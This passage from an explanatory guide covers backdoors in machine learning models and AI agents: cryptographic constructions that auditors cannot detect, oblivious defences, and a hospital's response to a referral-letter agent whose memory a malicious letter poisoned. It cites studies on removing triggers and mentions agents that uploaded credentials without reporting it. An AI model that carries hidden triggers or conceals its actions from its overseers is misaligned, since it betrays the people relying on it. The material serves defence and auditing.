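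A separate version fools an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then changes the network's answer.

| Version | Models it covers | Assumption | Auditor with the weights |
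|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | May find the signature check, but not an input that passes it |
| Random cosine features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions | Certain lattice problems are hard | Can't detect the backdoor |
| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative values into 0 | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard | Can't detect the backdoor |

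"Can't detect" here means no efficient procedure can tell an altered model from an unaltered one noticeably better than guessing. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and new encryption standards are also based on them.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on some lattice problems, but it doesn't undermine this proof. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* explains that the attack concerns module lattices, which have extra structure, while the proof relies on lattices in general. The attack also needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and it is faster than known methods only for enormous keys. Still, the proof rests on an assumption that hasn't been proved. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT who helped review the work, told Hindustan Times in *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*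 that "we should really think very hard about the assumptions we are using."

### How far the proofs apply to real models

Developers of modern models train many layers, including those that start out random. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their hidden pattern would survive such training. Their signature version can survive it, because they also show how to rebuild any network so that standard training steps leave its weights unchanged. An owner who fine-tuned such a network would notice that the training had no effect, though an attacker might try to protect only the signature check.

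Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version of the backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. This version is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the owner a provable advantage. It has three requirements:

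- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers keep changes in proportion, so a small change in what they receive can't cause a huge change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital picture.

The secret key is a list of numbers z. Adding z to any input x gives a different input with almost the same output:

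M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

This could make a security system treat two different pictures as a match. The proof doesn't show that an attacker could choose an arbitrary output, so the proven payload is much narrower than a hidden command in an agent.

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could do little better than guess whether someone planted z. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would limit that advantage to about 0.01, or one percentage point. Honest models of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The attacker's power comes from knowing such a pair, so even a perfect inspection of the weights would detect almost nothing.

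Other researchers have worked on models closer to those in everyday use, but with weaker guarantees. Eggen and colleagues put backdoors in two common types of image classifier, and the backdoors resisted five defences. They only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable, and they assume that the auditor has no clean model for comparison. They also criticise a proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pre-trained image classifiers. That proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights. An auditor who had the true original could compare the altered model with that instead.

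Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that in this proof even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and that the method is far too inefficient for practical use. So no proof shows that an ordinary large language model can have a backdoor that someone with its weights can't detect. There is also no proof that a scanner could find every backdoor in such a model.

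### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and the owner doesn't know which. To calculate x + y, the owner picks a random number u and uses the program for three sums:

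(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

Take n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and the random number u = 8. Working modulo 10, the program calculates 3 + 8 = 1, 4 − 8 = 6, and then 1 + 6 = 7. It never receives the original sum, 3 + 4, so a wrong answer planted for that sum has no effect. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the owner repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

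Goldwasser and colleagues extend this method to machine learning and prove that it can neutralise backdoors, including undetectable ones, without access to the weights. The proof makes no assumption about the suspect model that the owner can't check, but it does require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, at least approximately. The pattern can be a linear or polynomial formula, or a yes-or-no rule such as a short decision tree. For example, if f is a linear formula with no constant term, f(x + u) − f(u) equals f(x), so the owner can again replace a suspicious input x with random ones by choosing u at random.

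"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) also proposed defences. One is to add random noise to an input several times and average the answers, which cancels triggers that depend on a tiny change. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the owner uses can design a trigger that needs a bigger change. Another defence is to make the training company prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers supplied by the customer. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder when the company also designs the training.

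Christiano and colleagues modelled the problem as a game and found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. In their game, the attacker chooses the task but the input is random. In the version with random sums, no one chooses the task, but the attacker chooses the input. This is closer to the hospital's position, because anyone can send the hospital a letter.

The hospital could consider this kind of defence for a small model that predicts waiting time from a few measurements, if the true relationship is close to linear. It can't yet use the defence for its agent, because nobody has a simple formula for the correct reply to a referral letter.

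## What to do when a trigger is found or cannot be ruled out

An owner who can't find a trigger, or can't rule one out, can still stop the payload, because it needs all five conditions at once. If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the payload acts only when:

stored × running × trigger received × condition true × able to act = 1

Reliably blocking any one step that an attack depends on is enough to stop it. Removing the implant is the most lasting measure, but it is slow and can destroy evidence, so an owner should start by limiting what the payload can do.

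### Limit what the payload can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody knows the trigger. The hospital's agent needs to read letters and save drafts, but not to delete records, change its own settings or send mail. A program outside the agent should enforce these limits, and a person should approve any action that can't be undone, such as sending a record outside the hospital.

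The person approving an action has to see the action itself, including the recipient and the attachment. The agent's description can leave things out, as when the SilentCall agents uploaded credentials without mentioning it. Approving 200 letters a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so it's better to ask for approval rarely.

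The hospital should also block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses. A separate device has to do the blocking, because an implant in the server's firmware can bypass the server's own firewall. Some updates will fail until staff add the right addresses to the list. An implant can also still hide data in traffic to a listed address.

Cutting connections can set off a dead man's switch, so if there is time, staff should first make a backup that the server can't reach. If patient data is already being sent out, they should disconnect the server at once.

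### Keep the trigger out or make its condition fail

A firewall in front of the server can reject packets from unknown senders before a silent listener gets a copy. It won't stop a trigger inside permitted web traffic, or one that another infected machine relays from within the network.

An agent's harness can leave out information that the model doesn't need. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained agents to misbehave when the system prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik or gave an IP address in a certain range. Deleting those two fields would block both triggers, but not another trigger in the study, a request written in French.

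Filtering what an agent reads and saves is less reliable. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested attacks that stay dormant in an agent's session, memory or skills (saved procedures). Checking incoming content and anything the agent stored roughly halved the average success rate, from 31.8% to 16.4%.

The harness can also give the model a fixed date. If the prompt always gives 1 June 2025, a trigger that tests only this date is either always active, in which case the payload should appear during testing, or never active. With a fixed date, the model cannot work out how long a patient has waited, so ordinary code has to calculate the number of days and pass it to the model. Dates in letters are harder to remove, and a mention of a recent event can still reveal the year.

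Setting back the server's own clock is a worse option, because it makes security certificates fail and puts the wrong times in the logs. It might delay the trigger by a few days if the auditor has found a date trigger in a program that the hospital can't replace immediately.

### Stop the implant from running

Unplugging the server stops any implant in it. If the server has to stay plugged in, staff can turn off Wake-on-LAN and disconnect the management controller's network port. Some controllers can also use the server's main network port, so the auditor should check whether that option is enabled. Once the controller is disconnected, administrators have to go to the machine to repair it.

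For a suspected trigger in the weights or the harness, it's enough to stop the agent and disable its hooks and scheduled tasks. The rest of the server stays available, but clerks have to write the replies themselves. An implant that remains in storage can run again as soon as somebody restarts the system.

### Save evidence before wiping anything

The evidence in working memory disappears first. The auditor should copy the memory and the lists of running programs and open connections before anyone restarts or unplugs the server. Disconnecting the server from the network doesn't erase its memory, so staff can stop a leak and still make the copy.

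The auditor then copies the disk, the firmware in each flash chip, the TPM's record, the model files and the agent's stored state, including its prompts and tool calls. Each copy needs a hash and a note of who made it and when. The copies should go somewhere the suspect server can't write to. If staff replace a chip or drive, they should keep the old one.

The hospital should tell its security team, the maker of the affected part and the national cybersecurity agency. If it suspects a crime, it should also tell the police. If the affected part is a model, the hospital should also contact the publisher and the site that hosts the file, since other users may have the same copy. Privacy law may require a report to a regulator and to patients, sometimes within days. Staff should make these reports by phone or from an unaffected computer, because an attacker may be reading the hospital's email.

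The report shouldn't contain the trigger as plain text, because other AI agents may read the mailbox it is sent to, and the trigger could activate them. Putting the trigger in a password-protected attachment avoids this.

An alarm from a scanner, with no confirmed payload, calls for a private question to the supplier and not yet a public accusation.

### Remove the implant from the lowest layer up

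The hospital should clean the firmware before it reinstalls the operating system, because firmware can alter the operating system. The management controller can rewrite the main firmware, so staff should clean or replace both before either one runs again.

| Layer | How to remove the implant | Cost | How removal can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Replace the chip, or the whole board | New hardware and a long wait | The replacement comes from the same bad shipment |
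| Firmware | Write a clean copy straight to the flash chip with an external device | Skilled work, and a mistake can disable the board | Another component writes the implant back |
| Operating system and programs | Wipe the disk and install from a trusted source | Downtime and new settings | The installer or a backup contains the implant |
| Model weights | Delete the model and use another | New tests, and perhaps worse answers | The replacement has the same trigger |
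| Harness | Clear the stored state and rebuild it from approved entries | The agent loses what it has saved | A copy survives on another machine |

An ordinary firmware update is an unreliable way to remove a firmware implant, because the suspect firmware may be what installs the update or reports that it succeeded. Writing the new firmware with an external device avoids this. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* recommend that manufacturers build in secure recovery as well as protection and detection. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes servers that stop starting up when a component fails its check, then replace the firmware with a "golden" copy from protected memory. Restoring that copy does not remove the implant if the manufacturer's own signed version contains it.

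The owner may have to recover each component separately. TechTarget gives the example of a disk controller and notes that some vendors provide no firmware updates. If no update exists, the owner may have to replace the part.

Restoring a backup can reinstall the implant. Any copy of the Polish train's software from the months before it failed would have included the lock. The owner needs a backup from before the implant arrived, which may be long before it activated. Often the owner can't establish when it arrived. It's safer to restore only data and reinstall programs from their publishers. Someone should read the old settings, scheduled jobs and agent memories before restoring them. Even old letters are a risk, because the agent may reread a malicious one and save the same rule to its memory again.

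Staff should also change passwords and keys, using a clean machine, since the implant may have copied the old ones.

### Training out a backdoor with a known trigger

Deleting a downloaded model usually takes less work than repairing it. The replacement must be checked too, because two models trained on the same web pages could have picked up the same poison. Hu and colleagues' experiments make this more credible. An owner who has spent a lot on fine-tuning may still want to keep the model. Matsuoka, citing *Sleeper Agents*, warns that further training is "not a dependable sanitization procedure", but some newer methods work much better than ordinary retraining.

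Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put six backdoors into each of two models with 4 billion weights. At first, about 99% of prompts with the trigger produced the payload. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples reduced this rate to an average of 65% to 69%. Adding the known trigger to those examples, so that the model learned to ignore it, reduced the rate to just under 30%.

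Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without training. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find the direction b in which the trigger pushes them. If b has length 1 and W is a table of weights that produces part of a layer's output, the basic edit is:

W′ = W − b bᵀ W

The edited weights can no longer produce output in direction b. If the old output was (3, 4) and b is (0, 1), the new output is (3, 0).

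In one test, this basic edit also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points, because b overlapped with the directions that make a model refuse. NEEDLE adds a correction that protects those directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. Across all six backdoors, the payload still appeared on 1.7% of triggered prompts in one model and 5% in the other. Backdoors that inserted a secret key into program code disappeared, while one that made the model refuse ordinary requests still worked 15.5% of the time.

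Even a 5% success rate may be too high if the attacker can try again. Someone who sent 20 letters with the trigger would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

### Training out a backdoor with an unknown trigger

An owner who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor, called a dummy, whose trigger they do know. They then train the model to ignore the dummy's trigger and hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

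There is some reason to expect this. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared how different triggers changed a model's activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.8 to 1 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. But all these backdoors had the same payload, making the model answer harmful requests, and the method assumes that the owner knows what kind of payload to imitate.

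In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two dummies and assumed no knowledge of the attacker's payload. On three models that classified film reviews, the attacker's trigger then worked 4.4% of the time on average, compared with 41% to 90% after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model.

Removing one backdoor can also suppress others, but not for every payload. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed them one at a time. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", nearly always survived the removal of other kinds. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors.

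The August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues is the closest to the hospital's case, because it used agents whose backdoor payloads were tool calls, such as deleting a folder or transferring money. In 115 experiments, just installing the dummy backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger now set off the dummy's payload, so an owner who tries this should choose a harmless payload.

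Training the agent to ignore the dummy's trigger then removed most of the remaining backdoors. In the table, a backdoor counts as cleared if its trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

| Attacker's backdoors in the model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Installed a dummy | About 56% erased |
| One | Installed a dummy, then trained the agent to ignore it | 35 of 40 cleared |
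| Two to four | Installed a dummy | 28 of 78 erased |
| Two to four | Installed a dummy, then trained the agent to ignore it | 19 of 21 cleared |
| Two to four | Trained the agent to ignore one of the attacker's own triggers | 52 of 60 others cleared |

An attacker can thus make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors. The dummy worked better when its trigger resembled the attacker's. When both triggers were places, for example, the original backdoor never survived intact. But an owner who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately choose a similar one.

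All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights in one harness. Before any training, the model completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, and one version of the cleaning lowered that rate by about 4 percentage points. Huang and colleagues looked inside a cleaned model that did the user's task correctly and still found traces of the trigger in its intermediate layers. Later training might reconnect those traces to a payload, though they didn't test this.

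### Latent adversarial training

Another approach is to search for the trigger's effect inside the model instead of searching for the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version. One step finds a small change to the activations that makes the model prefer a harmful answer. The next step adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer despite that change. If h is the activations, δ the change and θ the weights, the training looks for:

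min over θ of max over small δ of loss(θ, h + δ)

The loss is high when the model prefers the harmful answer. The owner needs examples of roughly what the payload looks like but does not need to know the trigger.

The researchers tried this on five models with a trigger that made them answer harmful requests. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, answers to prompts with the trigger scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training (which rewards the better of two answers) and 2.7 after latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

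The paper counts all five cases as successes, but the trigger may still have had some effect. In that example, the cleaned model scored 4.3 without the trigger and 2.7 with it. In another example, the scores were 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it.

Later tests of a close relative, BEEAR, were less encouraging. It searches for harmful changes in the same way, at an early point in the model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested it and three other defences on two kinds of poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired answer, so no answer looks wrong. These are the average rates at which the trigger still worked on a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

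| Defence | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | About 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | About 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

An owner seldom knows how an attacker poisoned the data, so can't tell which defence to choose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR's success against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests depended strongly on the model. The survey also cites a backdoor called EmbedX, against which BEEAR offered almost no protection. Narrow training may be one cause. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which is about general safety rather than backdoors, argues that earlier methods usually search for changes that lead to a single harmful answer, and so prepare the model for too few kinds of bad behaviour.

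These results support using such training as an extra precaution on a model the owner has to keep, but they don't justify restoring the model's permissions.

### Test whether the removal worked

If the trigger is known, the auditor should run it on an isolated copy before and after cleaning. Without the first run, a clean result afterward might only mean that the test didn't work. If the payload doesn't activate in N tries after cleaning, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit on how often the trigger still activates it.

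The auditor also has to check whether cleaning the model has given the trigger a new payload. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how a common cleaning method, which penalises the attacker's answer, can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a model that sorts letters gives "routine" a 90% probability when the trigger is present, and cleaning cuts this to 10%. The other 80 points have to go to the remaining answers, and nothing guarantees that the correct one gets them. Comparing the model's answers with and without the trigger reveals a new wrong answer that checking only for "routine" would miss.

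After a model is cleaned to remove a known trigger, other inputs may still activate the backdoor. In tests on image classifiers, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that after cleaning, the original trigger worked only 8% to 21% of the time, but calculated alternatives worked 63% to 87% of the time. Classifiers without a backdoor can also be fooled by some inputs, so an auditor should run the same search for alternatives on one of them for comparison.

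The auditor should repeat the tests whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses the model, because a suppressed payload can return. Harsher attempts to remove the payload may do more harm than good. The most aggressive training in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* only halved how often the most resistant model produced its payload, and it cut that model's score on a maths test by more than 20%.

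If the trigger is unknown, the auditor can still test the cleaning method by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy, cleaning that copy without using the planted trigger, and then trying the trigger. If the trigger still works, the method is unreliable. If it no longer works, that is only weak evidence about the attacker's backdoor, because Bouger and colleagues found that the effect varies with the payload.

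For firmware, the auditor reads the flash chips again after several restarts, in case another component has written the implant back. The server should then run for a few weeks with dummy data while a separate device records its traffic.

### The hospital's completed audit

Suppose the audit found one implant, the rule about transplant patients that a malicious referral letter added to the agent's memory. Staff disconnect the agent's mailbox, save the memory and the letter as evidence, and check the logs for letters the agent has already sent. They then clear the memory and keep the malicious letter away from the agent. The other checks found no implant but can't fully rule one out.

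| Part | Checks done | Remaining doubt | Chosen measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A spare GPU worked for three months without a network | A Trojan with a different trigger | Keep the chips and allow only necessary connections |
| Firmware | Hashes match, except for a network card with no reference | The card, or an implant in signed firmware | Replace the card, turn off network start-up and use a separate firewall |
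| Operating system and programs | Every packet filter belongs to a known program, and tests with later dates found nothing | A trigger that needs a secret value | Repeat the checks after each update |
| Model | The hash matches, the Haystack scan is clean and 3,000 ordinary letters caused no problem | A trigger from the publisher or from poisoned web text | Leave the date out of the prompt and let the agent only save drafts |
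| Agent's stored state | One malicious rule found and removed | A reworded copy on another machine | Search shared storage and stop letters from creating rules |

The agent could still produce a misleading draft. A clerk might not notice a wrong dose, so before any draft with medical advice goes out, a clinician compares it with the original letter.
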